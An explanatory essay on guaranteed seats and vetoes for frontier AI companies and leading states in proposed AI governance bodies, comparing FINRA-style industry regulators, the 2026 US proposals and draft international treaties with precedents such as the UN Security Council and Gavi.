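# Reserved seats and vetoes for frontier AI developers and leading states in AI governance bodies

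## What are reserved seats and vetoes?

A reserved seat is a place on a decision-making body that belongs to a named holder or class of holders, who don't have to win it in an open election. A veto is one member's power to block a decision that the others support. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have both. In AI governance, both appear in proposals for a national or international body with shared authority over advanced AI. Such a body could set binding rules for frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) and for the states that host them.

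Such an authority starts from a weak position because the companies and states it is supposed to bind already hold the models, most of the chips and much of the expertise. A government can compel a company on its own territory, although its regulators will still depend on that company for information, but nobody can compel a leading state to sign a treaty. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed getting states to take part among the main challenges for an international AI governance organization. They thought it might be especially important to include the countries with frontier firms, and noted that the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain are concentrated in a few countries. They added that a group of like-minded states could decide things faster but might find it harder to enlist the others afterwards.

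A holdout's bargaining power depends on its outside option, or what it would get by staying out. For whoever leads in AI, that may be quite a lot. Ho and colleagues suggested several ways to make joining more attractive than staying out, including access to AI technology or computing resources for those who join, and import restrictions on AI from countries that do not meet the organization's standards. A guaranteed role is a different kind of inducement because it offers the holdout control within the organization.

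*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (Forethought, 2026) describes the trade-offs between voting rules. Majority voting is quick, but members who expect to lose votes are reluctant to join. Unanimity reassures everyone but makes it hard to pass anything. Giving powerful states extra votes makes them more likely to join but leaves weaker states more exposed to exploitation. The overview is a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models, so it is more useful for orientation than as an authority, but the trade-offs it describes come from an established literature in law and political science. By its figures, about 45% of international organizations in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% used unanimity and 20% used weighted votes.

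### The devices, from weakest to strongest

An advisory place, the weakest kind, lets its holder speak but not vote. Article 31 of the United Nations Charter allows a UN member outside the Security Council to join a discussion "without vote" whenever the Council considers that the question specially affects that member's interests. This is a rather weak guarantee, because the Council's own members decide when the condition is met. Article 32 is firmer because it requires the Council to invite any state that is a party to a dispute under consideration, again without a vote.

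A voting seat gives its holder one vote, equal to every other member's. Companies already hold such seats at Gavi, a public–private partnership that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) recounts that vaccine manufacturers have sat on the board since its first formal meeting in 1999. They now have two seats, one for makers from industrialized countries and one for makers from developing countries. According to Gavi, the board has 18 representative seats, 9 for independent individuals and one for the chief executive, who does not vote. The manufacturers therefore cast 2 of the 27 votes and cannot block a decision by themselves.

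They also lose those votes on the questions that affect them most. In 2011 the board asked the manufacturers to leave the room before it discussed whether to fund vaccines against further diseases. The manufacturers thought this was too harsh, because they could have given the board useful information, such as production lead times. According to Klabbers, the board later adopted a milder rule under which any organization that might receive funding as a result of a decision may attend, make a statement and answer questions, but may not vote.

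In weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, usually based on their economic size or financial contribution. The World Bank's *United States* page lists the American share of votes in the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the bank's main lending arm, as 16.05% on 1 April 2026. That is a large share for one of 189 members, but ordinary decisions need only a majority, so the United States can be outvoted.

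The same share of votes can give a member much more power where decisions need a supermajority. If a decision needs a fraction *q* of all the votes, any member with more than 1 − *q* can block it alone, which is called having a blocking minority. China has one in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank whose creation it led. The bank's founding articles, as published by China Daily, define a "Super Majority" as two-thirds of the governors, one for each member, who must also represent at least three-fourths of the total voting power. China has 26.4% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), so a decision fails even if every other member supports it, because together they have only 73.6%. The governors need a Super Majority to suspend a member that has broken its obligations,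 for example, according to an AIIB securities filing reproduced by CapEdge. China's power to block depends only on its vote share and the threshold, so it would disappear if China's share fell to 25% or below, or if the members lowered the threshold far enough.

The veto in the UN Security Council does not depend on shares. Under Article 27 of the Charter, each of the Council's fifteen members has one vote, and any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A single permanent member can therefore block a decision that the other fourteen members support. The nine-vote rule also restrains the permanent members, who need at least four of the ten elected members to pass anything, and any seven members can block a decision by withholding their votes. The article's one exception, for conflicts of interest, requires a party to a dispute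 to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. It does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force, so a permanent member may veto enforcement measures against itself.

Finally, a member may be able to veto amendments to the founding text. The United States has this power at the World Bank, where an amendment needs three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. It holds 16.05% of the votes, just over the 15% above which a member can block an amendment. As Lichtenstein (2018) explains in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context*, the threshold used to be 80%, so a veto required more than 20% of the votes. In 1989, when the American share was about to drop below 20%, the members raised the threshold to 85%, which preserved the American veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that the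 United States has since let its share decline to make room for new members while protecting its veto over major decisions.

This last device, a veto over amendments, ranks highest because it protects everything else the holder has. A member with this veto can block any amendment that would take away its seat or its votes, though the veto does not apply to the body's daily business.

### Permanent seats and reserved domains

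People thinking about guaranteed roles for AI leaders often look to two precedents. The first is the United Nations Security Council. Article 23 of the UN Charter names five permanent members: the Republic of China, France, the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and a retiring member cannot stand for immediate re-election. A permanent seat gives a state a share of real authority, since all UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. The parallel with AI is in why the permanent members got their special status. According to Forethought, the powerful countries insisted on the veto, and the small countries insisted in return on a high number of votes. The states whose absence would have most harmed the new body were thus guaranteed a place in it.

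The other body of experience comes from countries that moved from dictatorship to elected government. Valenzuela (1990), in *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1992, gave the name "reserved domains" to areas of policy that former rulers and their allies keep out of the hands of elected officials. His main example was military budgets and promotions in Chile. He distinguished reserved domains from tutelary powers, which are vague and general rights to supervise the government, such as an army claims when it calls itself the guarantor of the constitution. He also distinguished them from the ordinary ways democracies put some decisions beyond the reach of a majority, such as making a central bank independent. Recognized representatives negotiate these ordinary limits, whereas a reserved domain rests on an open or veiled threat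 from people who answer to no electorate and could bring the new system down.

Valenzuela built on the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's observation that a country leaving dictatorship goes through two transitions. The first puts an elected government in office, and the second makes democracy work in full. Reserved domains can ease the first by assuring powerful people that the new government will leave their interests alone, but they then obstruct the second, which may require removing them. Linz and Stepan (1996) took up the idea in *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, counting "reserve domains" among the factors that can leave an elected government decisively constrained. Similarly, a concession that gets an AI authority founded may later keep it from doing its work.

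A negotiated agreement in which power holders accept new rules in return for such guarantees is called a pact. In the classic account, which Encarnación (2003) reviews in *The Legacy of Transitions*, O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter (1986) held that pacts are desirable where they are possible because they make a viable democracy more likely. They also held that pacts reduce competition, limit accountability to the wider public and deliberately distort the equality of citizens. Adam Przeworski, another political scientist, warned that pacts can turn into "cartels of incumbents against contenders". Encarnación thinks the literature has become too gloomy. Spain negotiated nearly every step out of the Franco dictatorship and still became a consolidated democracy, which he attributes to the broad range of parties involved and their deep roots in society. If he is right, the outcome of a pact depends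 a good deal on who takes part besides the power holders.

### Where the analogies strain

Seats for companies differ from seats for states because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, while a legislature can bind the companies in its territory without their consent. Offering a developer a seat on a national body therefore secures its cooperation, and perhaps better information, but the state already has the legal authority. Companies also merge, change owners and go bankrupt, so a seat that belongs to a named company could pass to a buyer nobody had in mind. The Gavi rule on conflicts of interest would also be hard to apply to AI developers. Vaccine makers can recuse themselves from decisions that affect their income and still vote on many others. Nearly all the decisions of a body that regulated frontier AI would affect a frontier developer's business, so a developer that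 recused itself from them would rarely vote.

The study of reserved domains fits companies somewhat better than one might expect, though. Valenzuela listed capitalists, along with soldiers, monarchs, judges and senior civil servants, among those who can impose such domains on an elected government. He emphasized privileged access to some crucial element of state power and a credible threat to destabilize the new order. It is unclear whether frontier developers have comparable access or leverage, and this probably varies by country.

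Another difficulty is that a junta negotiating its exit is losing power, while a company or state that leads in AI may expect to be stronger next year. The junta wants guarantees because it expects to have little else soon. A leader that expects to grow stronger has less reason to sign anything today, and if it does sign, its veto adds to a growing advantage instead of making up for a shrinking one. A leader that sees rivals catching up is closer to the junta's position and has good reason to want a role that would outlast its lead. Entrenchment here means using a guaranteed role to keep an advantage that would otherwise be lost.

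Leads in AI can also be short. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A company can stay in front by replacing its models, so the leading companies do not necessarily change every year. But the same five countries have held the permanent seats on the Security Council since 1945, and few people would try to predict the five leading AI developers even ten years ahead.

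### Four questions to ask of any guaranteed role

Phrases such as "a seat at the table" cover arrangements that differ widely in who holds the role, what the holder can block, how the holder gets the role, and how it ends.

The holder may be a single state or company, or a class of them. Gavi, for example, reserves a seat for the vaccine makers of developing countries as a group. The members of a class have to agree on one representative, who then speaks for competitors as well.

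A holder's power to block decisions ranges from none, for an advisory seat, to a veto over any change to the body's founding text. The value of a veto also depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body makes no decision. A developer with a veto can protect its own AI training if training is allowed unless the body forbids it, but can hold up another developer's training if the body must first give permission.

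The main difference in how holders get their role is between named seats and formula seats. A body's founding text specifies who holds a named seat. Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, although the People's Republic has represented China at the UN since 1971 and Russia now holds the Soviet seat. A formula seat goes to whoever ranks high enough on some measure. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, partly uses this method. Forethought counts 13 of its 35 seats as set aside for states with advanced nuclear technology. A formula helps only if members reapply it as the facts change. Votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are supposed to reflect economic size, but China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service finds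 that its voting share has not kept up.

A holder's term can end while the guarantee of a seat continues. In June 2026 a committee of Gavi's board recommended Mahima Datla for the developing-country industry seat until 30 June 2029 (Gavi, 2026). The industry keeps the seat when that term ends. A sunset clause, which ends a guarantee at a set date or event, would remove the seat itself. The UN Charter's articles on the Security Council set no such date for the permanent members. If a body has no sunset clause and the holder can veto amendments, the role ends only when the holder agrees to give it up.

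## What would AI companies hold in a national standards body?

AI companies have already held seats on one federal body, but with no power over rules. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. They advised the secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports, but the secretary was free to ignore their advice. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including those on this board.

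Several plans from 2026 would give companies a much larger role. Companies would fund a private body, sit on its board and vote on rules that bind every frontier developer, though a government agency could overrule them. Most of these plans model the body on the regulator of American stockbrokers.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees supply its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

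According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, so the industry governors cannot carry a vote by themselves. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Industry governors must have a current or recent association with one, and small, midsize and large firms each elect some of them.

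Brokers have seats and votes on FINRA's board, but the government holds the veto. A substantial new rule needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. It can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

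### The plans of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed in April 2026 that Congress create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. Thomas argued that a developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and loses customers, so each developer is tempted to cut corners unless all of them must follow the same rule. The new body would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that by then included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI. Companies above some threshold of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join and pay fees. Each would get its own seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom a new supervising agency would have to approve. The agency would also have the final say over rules and penalties.

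This would give companies far more say than FINRA gives brokers. Very few of FINRA's 3,000 firms have one of their own people on the board, whereas an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, all with a vote. Thomas acknowledged that such a small membership concentrates power and called for strong independent representation. But the April article did not specify how many directors would be independent, so it is unclear whether the companies would have a majority.

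In June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI policy, and only Google's included company seats. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that already tests models. Congress would fund CAISI properly and, once the office had enough expertise, require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

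OpenAI's plan has no industry board, but it leaves a developer with more control over its own models than a board seat would. A company with one vote among twenty can be outvoted, but under OpenAI's plan it decides for itself whether to release a model. It must still publish the evaluation's findings and explain how it responded. The default also favors the developer, because the release goes ahead if the government does nothing.

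Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published eight days later, would instead give industry no seats or votes. Developers would have to engage independent evaluators, and a government agency would act on the results. The agency could fine developers, ban them from releasing further models until they correct a violation and, in extreme cases, limit models already in use. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The agency would review those thresholds each year with input from industry, academics, other government bodies and civil society.

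The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the power to block separates the two frameworks. The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because Anthropic offered several options. In one, the agency could obtain remedies only by going to court. In another, it could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk in the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation, and not on its own assessment of risk. Much would then depend on the evaluators, whom the developers would usually choose. Anthropic recognized that companies might shop for a lenient evaluator, and suggested assigning highly rated ones at random in the most serious cases.

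Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopts the SRO model and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Any company that develops a frontier model would become a member. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions. Industry would fund the FARO, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it, with an "ultimate veto". The FARO would first oversee annual audits of whether developers follow their own published safety procedures, then move on to standards for the models themselves once it had developed them.

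Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed with a personal essay on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger warranted it.

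The essay placed independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but did not mention company seats. In an interview the same day, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the proposal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency with the power from the start to block releases.

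By then the government had its own reasons to want a standing body. In June it had used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its newest models and had then pressed OpenAI to limit a release, both times without an established procedure. On 17 July, three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The regulator would resemble FINRA, take industry input and report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan (Claims Journal, 2026). President Trump had not yet looked at it (ThinkAdvisor, *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). At the end of July Thomas complained that the proposals so far included little institutional detail, although those details would decide whether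 such a body worked.

In August, officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization covering companies with state-of-the-art models, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the planned body as a public-private organization that would supervise model releases. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that industry would have run the regulator under either option being considered in early September. So Washington does not seem to have been divided over the companies' role. The heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed any new regulation.

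### A standards body without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead by themselves. They had already been discussing a joint standards body in private, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to launch the body without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

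According to 李's article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays more of that report, the authority would support outside testing before release, set norms for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on the list. The group had not decided who could join the authority or whether the authority would run tests itself. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had not set out any enforcement powers either.

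Besides holding seats, the founders of such a body write its charter, choose its first leaders and decide who else gets in. The authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standards later, and that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry. But the authority would lack the compulsory membership and rules with the force of law that give FINRA its power. A developer that disliked a rule could leave, so it would have little need for a veto.

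When the plan became public, the three companies hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December 2026, it is still safest to treat the authority as a plan, with its seats, voting rules and budget unsettled. On 1 October, Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted a separate industry accord for the White House, which Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

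### Thomas's design in full

Thomas's account of who would hold what, published on 30 July, is the most complete, and it revises the April proposal in several ways. The largest change is that members would elect a shared group of industry governors instead of each having its own. Thomas argues that an elected governor is less able to push a rule that helps one company at the expense of the others, and that a board with a seat for every company becomes too large to work once it also has an independent majority.

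Thomas concedes that the founding developers may not accept this at first. The law could therefore give each of them its own seat for a transitional period and switch to elections once membership passes a set number. This sunset clause would depend on an event that may never happen. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so membership could stay below the set number for years while the founders kept their seats. A fixed end date as a backstop would ensure that the transition ends, though Thomas does not propose one. The design also does not specify whether each company would have one vote in the elections or whether larger developers would have more.

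Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. These rules matter more now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private board, rather than its supervisor, for protection from political swings. The independent majority would also guard against blocs of companies that own stakes in one another.

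A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor to the full board. The candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Since there would be no sitting independents at the start, the founding law would either name the first group or create a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and political representatives.

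This approval rule would be the companies' strongest power in the design. No company could block a rule alone, but the industry governors together could reject any candidate for an independent seat. Thomas reasonably wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and the same rule stops companies from filling those seats with friends. But the design does not cover a deadlock. On a board with nine independent governors and seven from industry, the independents would lose their majority after two terms expired if the industry governors rejected every replacement. Letting governors stay until their successors take over would prevent that.

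Membership would cover any organization with a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market had passed that mark by July. Thomas calls this measure imprecise because it reflects the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and expects a capabilities test to replace it. The supervisor would make that change, with the SRO only advising. It could also designate companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid membership.

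Who sets the threshold matters because membership determines who bears the costs and who votes. Existing members would gain from setting the threshold to suit themselves. Google also started from 10^26 operations but would let either a federal standards agency or the FARO itself write the replacement. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the defining benchmarks. Of these designs, only Thomas's reserves the decision for the government.

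Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or sit on the board. Thomas argues that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. The US already treats foreign companies that list shares on its stock exchanges this way. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also have no part in the self-regulatory organization and would answer directly to the supervisor. Only American frontier developers would therefore have votes, although the rules would apply well beyond them.

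The April proposal would have funded the body through fees on developers, but by July Thomas preferred to charge companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. The law would set minimum and maximum rates, and the supervisor would approve the budget. The charge would reduce developers' leverage but not remove it, because Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models.

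The supervisor, which Thomas would now build out of CAISI, would approve every rule before it took effect. It could also ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Without that threat, Thomas expects the SRO to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The main risk of giving the supervisor these powers is that a politicized one could take over the drafting, so the law would limit its edits to listed subjects and allow courts to review them.

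Thomas admits that a government agency could in principle have the same advantages. Congress could let it pay engineers about $1 million a year, fund it with industry money and put company experts on its technical committees. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given an agency all of these features, whereas it has repeatedly given them to SROs. On this view, accepting company seats is part of getting a regulator with enough money and expertise. This argument depends on what Congress is willing to do, so it would weaken if Congress gave CAISI the hiring powers and funds that OpenAI has asked for.

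### What US law lets a private company decide

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow private parties to help make binding rules, but not to make them without government control. The classic case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agree on working hours with the representatives of a majority of miners. Their agreement bound every other mine. The Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate competitors with opposing interests. A board of leading AI developers that could bind smaller ones by its own vote would face the same objection.

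Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940). It reasoned similarly in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), which concerned a telephone subsidy fund. A private company calculates how much money the fund needs, but a federal agency decides the amount. Under these cases, AI companies may draft rules and vote on them as long as the supervisor can reject them. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules.

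The timing of the government's review also matters. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from carrying out a fast-track expulsion of a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed it or the time to seek review had run out. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect the rest of FINRA's work, but an AI standards body could face a similar challenge if it ordered a developer to withdraw its main product immediately. Thomas's July design largely avoids this problem by leaving the suspension of released models to the supervisor.

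A company veto over the government's own rules is harder to defend legally, as the long dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, suggests. A 2008 law told Amtrak and a federal agency to jointly write performance standards that could expose the freight railroads carrying Amtrak's trains to penalties. If the two could not agree, an arbitrator could decide. The appeals court in Washington struck this down in 2013, partly because the agency could not adopt its preferred version without Amtrak's permission. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. In 2016 the appeals court found that the law was unfair to the freight railroads because it gave regulatory power to a self-interested competitor. In 2018 it removed the arbitration clause and let the rest stand, because any standard would then need the agency's consent.

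A private veto is not always unconstitutional. In Currin v. Wallace (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made federal tobacco inspection compulsory in a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting there approved. But those growers were a large group deciding whether a fixed federal scheme would apply to their market. A few AI developers with a standing veto over safety rules, including rules for their rivals, would look more like Amtrak. Such a veto would at best lead to years of litigation. It would be safer to give companies a blocking minority inside the private body, as long as the supervisor could still write the rule itself.

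Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Alpine court did not hold that, but it left open whether people who exercise powers like FINRA's are federal officers. The Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint such officers. If the governors of an AI body were officers, courts could strike down Thomas's approval rule, because it lets private governors choose their colleagues. They could also strike down the provision that only the board may remove governors.

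Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, poses a separate problem. The leading case on industry-run regulators is North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015). Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board, which had sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Active supervision requires someone without a stake in the market to review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them.

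That ruling concerns state boards, so it does not directly govern a federal one. Thomas recommends that Congress write an antitrust exemption into the law founding a federal SRO. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such exemption if its founders launched it without government involvement. Companies may generally publish common testing standards, but they take a much larger legal risk if they agree to hold back models or slow development, since that limits what competitors offer. Hassabis wants a standards body to have the power to coordinate a slowdown, and OpenAI has asked for legal certainty so that developers can collaborate on safety. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

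## What would leading states hold in an international AI body?

An American standards body could bind only companies that do business in the United States. Rules for developers everywhere would need an agreement between states, and the most detailed drafts come from researchers rather than governments. Three of these drafts would give leading states a veto or something close to it. One would ban the most advanced AI, another would have a group of states build it together, and the third would put the rules into the chips.

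### A council of two

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers were using for models near the frontier that summer, and require permission for runs above 10^22. Any state could join, but an Executive Council would govern the agreement, and under Article III it "initially consists" of the United States and China.

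The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would decide by consensus, and "if consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." Any single member could also veto the technical body's decisions. Council members would fund this work through assessed contributions. The commentary compares the Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no member of that board has a veto.

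Article III contains one exception for emergencies. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. It is unclear whether a member could use its general veto to end the change sooner.

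Because the ban is the default, it would stay in place during a deadlock, and neither country could relax it without the other's agreement. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure. But the limits would probably need to come down over time, and either country could also block a lasting reduction. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of deadlock, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. The draft also bans research into better training methods, which should slow this trend, but according to its commentary, some progress may be impossible to stop.

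Some of the strongest powers belong to the United States and China by name rather than to all Council members. Under Article IV, a training run above 10^22 operations in any member state needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either "may withhold approval or require modifications." Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both countries unfiltered. A third country that joined the Council would gain a veto over the technical body but neither of these powers, unless the Council amended the articles.

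The two countries would also have a say in cases against themselves. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the Council's consensus, and the draft makes no exception for the country under suspicion, so either of them could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft's Council also decides whether a country has violated the agreement, presumably by consensus as well.

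The main check on either country is therefore what the other might do without the Council. Both would use their own intelligence services for verification. Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project to act against the project. The member would normally start with measures such as sanctions, and could use cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. The Council would review these actions afterwards, but the country that took them could probably block a finding against itself.

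Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power, or with leverage over AI development, may eventually join the Council. They leave the choice of members to negotiation and provide no separate admission procedure. Admission would presumably need either a Council decision or an amendment, and both require consensus, so the United States or China could block any candidate. Until then, the Council could invite other states to join its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues prefer a small Council because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve each change.

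Amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council". Other members may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on changes that will bind them. According to the commentary, major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the article requires only the Council's agreement. This gives the Council's members more power over amendments than the permanent members of the UN Security Council have. The permanent members can block an amendment to the UN Charter, but passing one also requires the support of two-thirds of the UN's members.

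A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them abroad under Council-approved control, and it remains subject to action under Article XII. The same terms formally apply to the United States and China, though it is hard to see who would enforce them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions. They also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

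They give two countries so much because, they argue, no agreement could work without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think the two countries together could bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. This is a good argument for including both countries and giving each a say over the rules, but a weaker one for letting a country block an inspection of itself, because the agreement depends on each country being confident that the other is not cheating.

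### A project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has nearly the opposite aim. It proposes that the United States and a group of allies jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Forethought published the note in January as work in progress. It expects many of the details to be wrong, but made them concrete so that others could criticize them.

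Votes would follow investment. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would share 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Of those eight, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. The project would reserve another 10% for countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and sell the remaining 23% in stages to other investors. China could buy a share but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. Taiwan would not be a founder either, because leaving it out makes China more likely to participate.

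Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The note gives two different rules for major decisions. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), while the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The choice between these rules matters because major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy it, whether a country is in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty.

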